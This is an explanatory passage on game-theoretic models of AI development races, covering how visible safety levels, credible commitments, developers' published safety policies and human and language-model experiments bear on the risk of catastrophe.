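Even slightly lower enmity gives the leader some reason to concede. With a capability range of 1, and the leader going first whenever safety is visible, the average risks are:

| Enmity *e* | Capability only | Capability and safety |
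|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Full enmity is an extreme assumption. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be far worse than losing the race. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing to a safe rival at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. Losing is halfway between the other two outcomes, so in the original model this team's enmity is 0.5, even though it gains nothing from a rival's victory. At that level of enmity, visible safety could reduce the risk considerably even if capabilities were public.

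Ludwig compares the same four combinations in ordinary contests, with effort in place of safety, and finds that players exert the most effort when they can see each other's actions but not each other's strength. In the race, this combination is the safest, though it would be the most dangerous if effort corresponded to cutting corners. A strong player in an ordinary contest can discourage its rival by visibly exerting a lot of effort. In the version with known strengths, a first mover who values the prize more than twice as much as its rival exerts just enough effort to make the rival give up. Recklessness doesn't discourage a rival in the same way. A dangerous victory by the leader is worth less to the loser, or nothing at full enmity, so the loser has less reason to accept defeat.

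## Whether disclosed safety levels can bind and be believed

The calculations so far assume that a team cannot change its safety level after disclosing it and that its rival sees the true level. According to *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a commitment brings a strategic advantage only if the player cannot reverse it and can reliably communicate it to the rival. AI developers, however, can rewrite their safety policies, and outsiders learn about a developer's precautions mostly from documents the developer writes.

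### When a team can revise its choice

In the example with unknown capabilities, where enmity and the capability range are both 1, Team A shows full precautions, Team B responds with a safety level of 0.82, and the disaster risk is 0.12. But once B has fixed its level, A would do better by secretly cutting its own to about 0.70. A's chance of winning would rise from 33% to 61% and its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.43, but the disaster risk would more than double, to 0.26.

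B can foresee this. If A is free to revise its level, and neither team sees the other's final choice, B has no reason to respond to the level A announced. Each team then chooses 0.5, as in the hidden race, and the risk returns to 0.50.

A penalty can hold A to its announcement if it is larger than A's gain from the revision. The next table, also a new calculation with the original payoffs, shows how large the penalty must be on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

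| A's announced safety | B's reply | A's best revision | A's gain from revising | Disaster risk if A keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.025 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.093 | 0.12 |

Even a penalty worth only 3% of a safe victory would hold A to a safety level of 0.75, lowering the risk from 0.50 to 0.31. Holding A to full precautions takes a penalty of more than 9%.

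### When rivals see the choice imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens to the first mover's advantage if there is a small chance that the second player misreads the first player's choice. The table below adapts his example to two labs, using the payoffs in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016). We add 3 to Lab B's payoff whenever Lab A tests, so that B benefits from A's caution, as it does in the race. This doesn't affect B's decision, because B gets the extra 3 whether or not B itself tests.

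| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Lab A skips | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever lab B does, lab A gets 1 more by skipping testing than by testing. B does best by copying A. If the labs can't see each other's choices, both skip testing and get 4. If B sees A's choice before making its own, A tests, B copies it, and both get 5.

Now suppose B relies on an inspector whose reports are right 99% of the time. If B is certain that A will test, it treats a report that A skipped as one of the inspector's rare mistakes, and tests anyway. But then A can skip and get 6, so it is not an equilibrium for A to test with certainty. If B is certain that A will skip, it dismisses favourable reports in the same way, and neither lab can gain by changing its choice. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies (where nobody chooses at random), however small the error rate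 is. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random. In one equilibrium of the example, A tests 99% of the time. B always tests after a favourable report and tests about half the time after an unfavourable one. Unfavourable reports are rare and equally likely to reflect a real skip or a mistake, so B is willing to either test or skip. The chance that B will skip after an unfavourable report is just large enough to make testing worthwhile for A.

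| Inspector's accuracy | How often A tests | How often B tests after an unfavourable report | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 80% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |
| 50% to 75% | never | never | 4 |

With accurate reports, A keeps nearly all of its advantage. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists only if the reports are right at least 75% of the time, though the threshold depends on the payoffs. Above that threshold, the equilibrium in which both labs always skip testing still exists, as does a third in which A rarely tests, so the theory alone does not determine what the labs will do. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a rule for choosing between equilibria that selects the one with frequent testing. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in games with more players,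 small errors typically leave at least one of the error-free outcomes almost unchanged.

A cost of observing a commitment can do as much damage as an error in observing it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if the second player has to pay even a little to see the first player's choice, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the choice were hidden. If B already expects A to test, B won't pay to check, so A can skip the test. The result covers price competition between firms with differentiated products, the kind of market that most resembles the safety race. It does not hold if the players make occasional mistakes in their reasoning. It may also fail when the second player can choose how precise its information will be. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium in such a contest that fully preserves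 the value of commitment.

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin. Each of three groups had 20 first movers and 20 second movers, who played a similar game for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The groups differed in how often the second mover received a false signal. The table shows how many first movers chose the action that pays off only if the second mover responds to it.

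| False signals | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With practice, most first movers committed despite the noise, as van Damme and Hurkens would predict. But AI developers can't practise a decisive race, so the first round may be a better guide to their behaviour. In that round, only about a third of first movers committed when one signal in ten was false. The students also knew the exact error rate, which nobody knows for a safety report.

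Bagwell's argument requires B to be so sure of A's choice that it ignores the evidence. Real developers are rarely that sure, because they don't know how much a rival's precautions cost or how much the rival fears a disaster. They should therefore learn something even from an imperfect report.

### What makes a safety claim believable

A developer can also misreport its safety deliberately. Its claim is convincing if a careless developer would lose more than it gained by making the same claim, while a careful developer would gain more than it lost. Suppose that a reputation for safety adds 3 to any developer's payoff. Giving outside evaluators free access subtracts 1 from a careful developer's payoff, in staff time, but 5 from a careless developer's, because the evaluators would expose it. Only the careful developer invites them in. If the evaluators could read only documents that the developer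 had prepared, the loss might be 1 for both. Both developers would then invite them, and rivals would learn nothing from the invitation.

The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty needed to deter cheating. In the race example, A gains 0.093 by announcing full precautions and secretly cutting them. If inspectors discover the cut half the time, a penalty of 0.19 is enough to deter it. If they discover it only one time in ten, the penalty has to be 0.93, nearly as much as a safe victory is worth.

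Even when a precaution is expensive, rivals may not believe a lab that claims to be taking it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A lab that spends this much on monitoring has less left for capability work. But a lab could announce the monitoring without running it, so rivals need some way to check.

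Outsiders can check a release pause fairly easily because customers can see whether a new model appears, though they can't see how fast development continues inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause like this is stronger evidence of caution if rivals know that the company has a model ready to sell, because a lab with nothing to release gives up nothing by pausing. Rivals therefore need to know something about a company's capability to judge its safety from a pause.

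Outside evaluators could supply better evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. This access makes it harder for a company to look better to them than it is, but it also lets the evaluators see capabilities the company might prefer to hide.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic's staff draft the report, and the chief executive and another company officer approve it. Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if the report covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers cannot have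 a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms. The company calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work.

Legal liability could make a false claim more expensive. In the continuous-time race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is existential. It works because smaller accidents and existential ones come from the same failure of alignment. A developer that can't tell them apart in advance has to account for lawsuits over the smaller ones, even though nobody could collect damages after an existential one. Verifying research is less promising in the model, because it slows the race during development but makes its final stage unstable.

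### Commitment devices and a cautious public project

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's credible commitment to caution slows its rivals too. When more firms race in this model, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so the same total resources produce faster development and a higher risk of catastrophe.

Above a certain market size, firms in the model keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Public warnings are therefore weak evidence of future restraint, because a chief executive may sincerely believe that the race is too dangerous and still prefer to stay in it. Rivals who know this will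 want stronger evidence than a statement of concern.

Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the same cutoff the market size falls. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may use additional resources to improve safety alongside capability. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market.

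The paper also considers cautious public entry, in which a government sponsors a project that puts safety ahead of speed. The project would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more careful. Its caution might be easier to believe than a company's because the project would not depend on sales. However, a government that feared a foreign rival would have its own reason to rush.

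A company can also commit to something other than a safety level, such as sharing its profits, a pledge that Bova and colleagues study. In a simple version with two teams, an enmity of 1 and unknown capabilities, suppose the winner must give a quarter of its prize to the loser. Losing to a safe rival is then worth a third as much as winning safely, which affects the teams' choices in the same way as lowering enmity to 2/3. With a capability range of 1, each team raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.75, and the disaster risk falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Neither team has to observe the other's safety, and a court can more easily verify that a company made a payment than that it took a precaution.

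### What developers promise about their rivals

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly and unilaterally committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

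Anthropic could always revise its old commitment, as the person who led the policy's rewrite notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Earlier versions of the policy had specifically warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

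The current policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with an approximate doubling of the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
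| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

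The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in the original model with public capabilities, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. In both cases the leader can be careful because it is ahead, and loses that freedom if a rival catches up. Anthropic's duty to delay then lapses, even if the rival has not changed its own safety level. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

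The other two commitments call for Anthropic to raise its own level of safety in response to a rival's caution. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so a single careless or secretive one can keep it from taking effect. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know which situation it is in, and says it intends to make its own safety efforts easy for others to understand.

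Some of this information concerns capability. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the model probably does not meet the threshold. Whether the first commitment applies depends partly on such judgments and on how close competitors are to the same point.

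Other developers have also linked their safeguards to their rivals' conduct. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if other developers took similar steps.

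With clauses like these, as in the basic race, competitors can respond to visible recklessness by lowering their own safety, just as they can respond to visible caution by raising it. But being ready to match a rival's safety cuts can also deter the rival from making them. If A binds itself to choose the same safety level as B, B wins half the races whatever level it chooses, so it gains nothing by cutting corners and takes full precautions. The disaster risk is then zero, and A's expected payoff is 0.50, compared with 0.33 if A commits to full precautions unconditionally.

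This works only if A keeps its promise after B has chosen, even though A would then prefer 0.82. It also requires one team to go first, because if both only promise to match each other, any common level satisfies both promises, including no precautions.

Amodei describes a way for companies to raise each other's safety standards that doesn't depend on such promises, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media. Amodei is an interested party, and his account involves competition for staff and reputation, which the basic race model leaves out. He also acknowledges that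 the leading company has the most influence over others, but that its lead speeds up the whole field.

All of these commitments are easy to revise. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026) and the July update. Most of the changes were small. The board approves each revision, and the company has to publish it by the day it takes effect, so competitors may get no advance notice. They may learn even later about a change in practice that doesn't alter the policy's text, because Anthropic generally discloses such changes in its next risk report.

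### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Rivals can learn about safety practices and dangerous capabilities from these documents, although the law lets developers leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

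The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but much of the resulting documentation goes to a regulator and not to the public. The regulator can use it to press a developer for more precautions, but rivals cannot respond to documentation they never see.

Securities law can lead companies to disclose information about capability without much about safety. A company that offers shares to the public has to give investors a document describing material risks, and Anthropic disclosed its judgment about AI-assisted research in one. Voluntary publications often cover both capability and safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reported that the Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and described the stronger safeguards this required.

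SB 53 also makes false claims riskier by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. But it may not make every voluntary promise legally binding. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its promises about competitors may fall outside the framework the law requires it to follow. Amodei proposes further legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators, which would make false claims easier to detect.

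SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small for a race with a large prize. In the example above, A would gain about 9% of the value of a safe victory by secretly abandoning full precautions. If that victory were worth $100 billion, the gain would be about $9 billion, so a fine alone would not deter A even if discovery were certain.

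## Repeated races in which players see each other's last safety choice

A developer that cannot commit itself to a safety level may still keep to it if its rivals would notice a cut and cut their own safety in response. This can work only in a race with more than one round, because rivals need time to respond. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such races with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population as players imitate those who earn more.

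In the model, two developers each need *W* steps to reach a dominant AI. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe work costs *c* and moves a developer forward one step, while Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* > 1. Each round, the developers also divide revenue of *b* from their current products in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A winner that always chose Unsafe then loses everything with probability *r*, and one that chose it half the time faces half that risk. Neither developer starts with an advantage, so there are no differences in capability to reveal.

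In the paper's main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. A developer then earns the following in each round, not counting the prize:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

For example, a safe developer with an unsafe rival moves 1 of every 2.5 steps the two take together. It therefore gets 40% of the revenue, or 1.6, and pays 1 for safety.

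The population contains three strategies. Some developers always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and conditionally safe developers start with Safe and then copy their rival's previous choice. Only the conditionally safe developers use information about their rival, and they see its actual safety choice one round late.

### When copying resists unsafe play

Suppose everyone copies and one newcomer always chooses Unsafe. Copying resists this invasion if the newcomer earns less per round than the copiers earn against each other.

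Take a race of 100 steps for a prize of 10,000. Two copiers stay safe throughout and finish together, so each earns 50 per round from its half of the prize and 1 per round from sales. The newcomer takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which comes to 150 per round, and earns about 2 per round from sales. It keeps this only if it avoids a disaster, so copying resists if

51 > (1 − *r*) × 152

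A population of copiers resists the newcomer only if the disaster risk *r* is above 66.4%. For a population that always chooses Safe and never retaliates, the threshold is 66.5%. Copying makes almost no difference because the newcomer gains half a step in the first round, and the copier then moves just as fast but never catches up. The copier's retaliation reduces the newcomer's sales from 2.4 to 2 per round, but the newcomer still wins the prize.

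The same calculation gives a different answer for longer races, where sales matter more than the prize:

| Steps to finish | Always safe resists if *r* is above | Copying resists if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 50% |

In the longest race, the newcomer earns about 2 per round against copiers who have turned unsafe, and the copiers earn 1 per round against each other. The copiers therefore resist the newcomer once the risk is above one half.

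Han and colleagues use a related test. A strategy passes if it is more likely to take over an unsafe population than unsafe players are to take over a population that uses it. In short races, copying and always choosing Safe both pass at a risk above 78%, and removing the copiers doesn't change the overall outcome. In very long races where customers never learn which products are unsafe, copying passes at 25% and always choosing Safe at 64%.

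Part of that advantage comes from the assumption that a copier who has turned unsafe but stays behind never suffers a disaster. In a variant where the winner's disaster also wipes out the loser's earnings, the thresholds become 50% for copying and 74% for always choosing Safe. Copying is still more robust, but by a smaller margin.

Copying also requires accurate information. If one of two copiers mistakes a safe choice for an unsafe one, it chooses Unsafe in the next round. Its rival copies that choice a round later, and the two then take turns choosing Unsafe until another mistake interrupts the pattern. The payoffs in the model assume that copiers never misread each other.

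For short races, the paper identifies a range of risks, from 33% to 78%, where unsafe play takes over even though both developers would earn more if both were safe. With five developers, the upper limit rises to 94% because one unsafe competitor can take the prize from all the others. Below 33%, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, and the paper advises against restraining them. That advice is based on a narrow measure of welfare, the developers' average earnings, which leaves out any harm a disaster would do to the public.

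### Being found out by customers

The model has a separate parameter for the chance that an unsafe developer is found out in a given round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same parameter and explains that exposure keeps customers from adopting the product. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and its rival gets all the revenue unless the rival is found out too.

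In these races, players who copy their rival's last safety choice can always see that choice, even when the chance that unsafe work is found out is zero. Raising that chance changes how much unsafe work earns but gives rivals no new information.

The two kinds of visibility can work against each other. The next table applies the invasion test to a very long race.

| Chance of being found out, per round | Always safe resists if *r* is above | Copying resists if *r* is above |
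|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 50% |
| 20% | 48% | 48% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |

When customers often find out that a product is unsafe, retaliating against an unsafe developer by cutting safety helps that developer. At a 50% chance of customers finding out, an unsafe newcomer earns 1.2 per round against a rival that stays safe, because customers who reject the newcomer's product can buy the safe one. It earns 1.5 against a copier that has turned unsafe, because half the time those customers find out that the copier's product is unsafe too. A developer whose customers are likely to detect unsafe products therefore does better to stay safe than to match its rival's safety cuts.

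In short races, exposure has almost no effect, because an exposed developer loses a round's revenue but keeps its chance at the prize. Han and colleagues find the same even if customers boycott the developer for the rest of the race. Exposure might matter more in reality, for instance if a regulator could bar an unsafe developer from releasing the final product.

### Pledges, sanctions and networks

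Copying the other player's last safety choice fails in a short race because it doesn't reduce the lead that player gained by being unsafe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies sanctions that do reduce it. Before the race, two developers can pledge to choose Safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. If one breaks it, the other can slow the offender down by giving up some of its own speed, or an outside institution can impose the slowdown.

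In one of the paper's examples, a sanction cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up faster. If the sanction instead reduces both speeds by 1, the punisher stops completely and the offender keeps its lead. A company has few lawful ways to slow a rival, so the version with an outside institution is more realistic.

Pledges also let a developer respond to the other's commitment or refusal before the first round. In the model, developers willing to commit choose Unsafe if the other refuses, so they don't lose half a step by finding out only after the first round. Developers that refuse to pledge can take risks without being sanctioned. The paper finds that pledges backed by sanctions produce more safety than sanctions alone in the middle range of risks, and avoid punishing unsafe work where the risk is low.

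Cimpeanu and colleagues change who competes with whom. When each developer races only against its neighbours on a grid, the results are nearly the same as before. Unsafe play becomes much less common when a few developers have many competitors and most have few. These simulations leave out the copying strategy, so the drop in unsafe play doesn't come from rivals seeing each other's safety choices.

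### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports how people played a short version of this game. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from round 2 onwards.

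The round payoffs were the ones in the first table above. Whoever was further ahead when the race stopped won 100 units, worth £2. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. The treatments differed only in the risk of a setback for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. After each round, players in every treatment saw both players' choices, how far each had advanced, and the earnings and risk each had accumulated.

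The next table compares their choices with the players' expected earnings and with the predictions of an evolutionary model of the experiment.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% | 59 | 7 |

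The predictions assume that players imitate success fairly reliably. With much more random behaviour, the model comes closer to the observed rates.

Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% treatments and found no difference between them. Participants chose Unsafe more often in the 10% treatment, but the researchers added it after seeing how people behaved in the other two. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% treatment, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

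Always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of these risk levels. Against a player who does so, the other player does better by choosing Unsafe in the first round and then copying the opponent's last choice. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this strategy wins the prize with a setback risk of only 10%. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. At that maximum risk, the only equilibrium among the strategies in the model is to start with Safe and then copy.

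The rival's last choice was the best predictor of what participants did next. In the fullest version of the main analysis, among participants whose own last choice was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after it had chosen Safe. At the average rate in the experiment, this corresponds to choosing Unsafe about 65% of the time after the rival chose Unsafe and 50% after it chose Safe.

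A second analysis, planned in advance to study attitudes to risk, gives weaker support. It accounts for differences between pairs of players in their general level of unsafe play. The estimated effect of the rival's last choice is then less than half as large and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Adding up the published estimates gives the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step a player is ahead:

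| Choices in the last round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind were more likely than leaders to choose Unsafe if they had just chosen Safe, but less likely if they had just chosen Unsafe. The paper directly tests only the first of these four figures, and the result was borderline, as reported earlier.

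None of these associations is necessarily causal. A player inclined to choose Unsafe also provokes unsafe replies, so the rival's last choice partly reflects the player's own earlier behaviour. Domingos and Han make the same point.

### How language models play it

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, repeats the game with seven language models. Each model played both sides of 30 two-player races, ten at each risk level, which gives 60 records of play per model. Before every choice, the prompt gave the round number, the maximum risk, the public state of the race and both players' previous choices.

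To see what the choices depended on, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each choice from five facts: the player's last choice, the rival's last choice, the gap in progress, the maximum risk and the round number. The last two columns give the share of the predictions that came from the rival's last choice and from the gap. These shares don't show whether a fact made players more or less likely to choose Unsafe.

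| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of rival's last choice | Weight of gap in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

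GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's last choice. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people, but its choices depended on the rival's last choice about as much as theirs did. The measured dependence for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, and it was playing against itself, so the rival's last choice only reflected the risk level.

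The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the statistical model predicted people's choices rather weakly. Given one safe and one unsafe choice, it correctly distinguished them 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rival's last choice accounts for about half of that predictive power.

The link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe depended on the prompt. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, since companies that often choose Unsafe move faster and are more likely to be in the lead.

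Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk, which Domingos and Han measured before the race, had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A player with that weakness might be unable to use what it sees of its rival's choices and progress.

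### What progress reveals about safety

In both experiments, players in every treatment saw their rival's safety choices and progress, so neither experiment can measure the effect of making safety visible, alone or in combination with capability.

Hiding the choices would not have been enough to separate them from progress. Everyone starts level, and a safe choice always moves a player 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, so

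lead = ½ × (player's unsafe choices − rival's unsafe choices)

A player who sees its rival move 1.5 steps knows that the rival chose Unsafe, and a player who has fallen behind has been more careful than its rival so far. The effect of falling behind could therefore equally be a reaction to the rival's safety record. The analysis cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of the two players' records. From round 3 onwards, it can separate the effect of the gap from that of the rival's latest choice, because the same number of unsafe choices can come in a different order.

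Progress in this game is closer to the score in the original race model than to capability. All players had the same strength and knew it, so the experiments provide no evidence about the effects of revealing differences in capability.

In the human data, players tended to match their rival's last safety choice, as one would expect if safety choices are strategic complements. If the association is causal, a player who always chose Safe would lower the rival's rate of unsafe choices from about 58% to 50%. That benefit is modest, and the player who always chose Safe would usually lose the race.

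In the one-shot race with visible safety, the outcome depended largely on the first team being more cautious because it expected its choice to be seen. Domingos and Han's participants all knew that their rival would see their choices, so the study doesn't show whether they would have been less careful in private.

### Treatments that would separate the two

A new experiment would need differences in strength that don't come from the players' choices. Each player could draw a random head start of, say, zero to three steps before the first round, and would always know their own. Across four treatments, players would see their rival's head start, their rival's last safety choice, both or neither.

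In all four, the screen would have to hide running progress until the end. It would also have to hide each round's earnings, because a player who chooses Unsafe and earns 2.4 instead of 2 can tell that the rival chose Safe. With these changes, players who see only safety choices know how careful their rival has been but not who is ahead. Those who see only head starts know who began ahead but not how the lead has changed.

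First-round choices would show whether people are more careful when they expect a rival to see what they do, because nobody has yet seen anything to respond to. Later rounds would show how people respond to a rival's last choice. Some participants could knowingly play against a computer that follows a fixed sequence, so that the two sides can't provoke each other. One computer could choose Safe and then Unsafe, and another Unsafe and then Safe. Both would have moved 2.5 steps after two rounds, so any difference in how people treat them must come from the order of the choices.

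The setback should also hit both players if the winner was careless. In the existing experiments, a player who stays behind is safe from it, whereas in the original race model a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The researchers would also need to assign people at random to all the treatments over the same period, and to recruit more participants. With about 100 people in each group, a difference of 8 percentage points was only just statistically significant. Testing whether visible safety helps less when capabilities are also visible requires comparing two such differences, which takes a considerably larger sample.

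## Races over time, where slowing down is the safety measure

In Domingos and Han's race experiment, a player's progress shows how careful the player has been. The connection is even closer in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists. In both models, a firm's only precaution is to slow or stop development. Its capability is the total of what it has chosen to build, so a rival that can observe its capability can also observe its restraint.

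This removes the contrast between capability transparency and safety transparency. In the original race model, teams don't choose their capability, and revealing it can raise the risk by showing two teams that they are close. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms are equally capable and know each other's starting positions, so during the race each can learn only what the other has chosen to do. The two papers therefore don't contradict the earlier finding, because their firms always have the information that raised the risk in the original model.

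Because slowing down is the only safety measure in these models, a lab whose training runs have failed looks as careful as one that has slowed down on purpose, and a lab that tests thoroughly while developing at full speed looks reckless.

### When a firm can stop only once

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin with this exchange and ask why coordination is hard.

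In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed pace. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms stop, the hazard is zero and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

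A firm that continues for another moment gains some profit and risks losing all of it. It prefers to stop once

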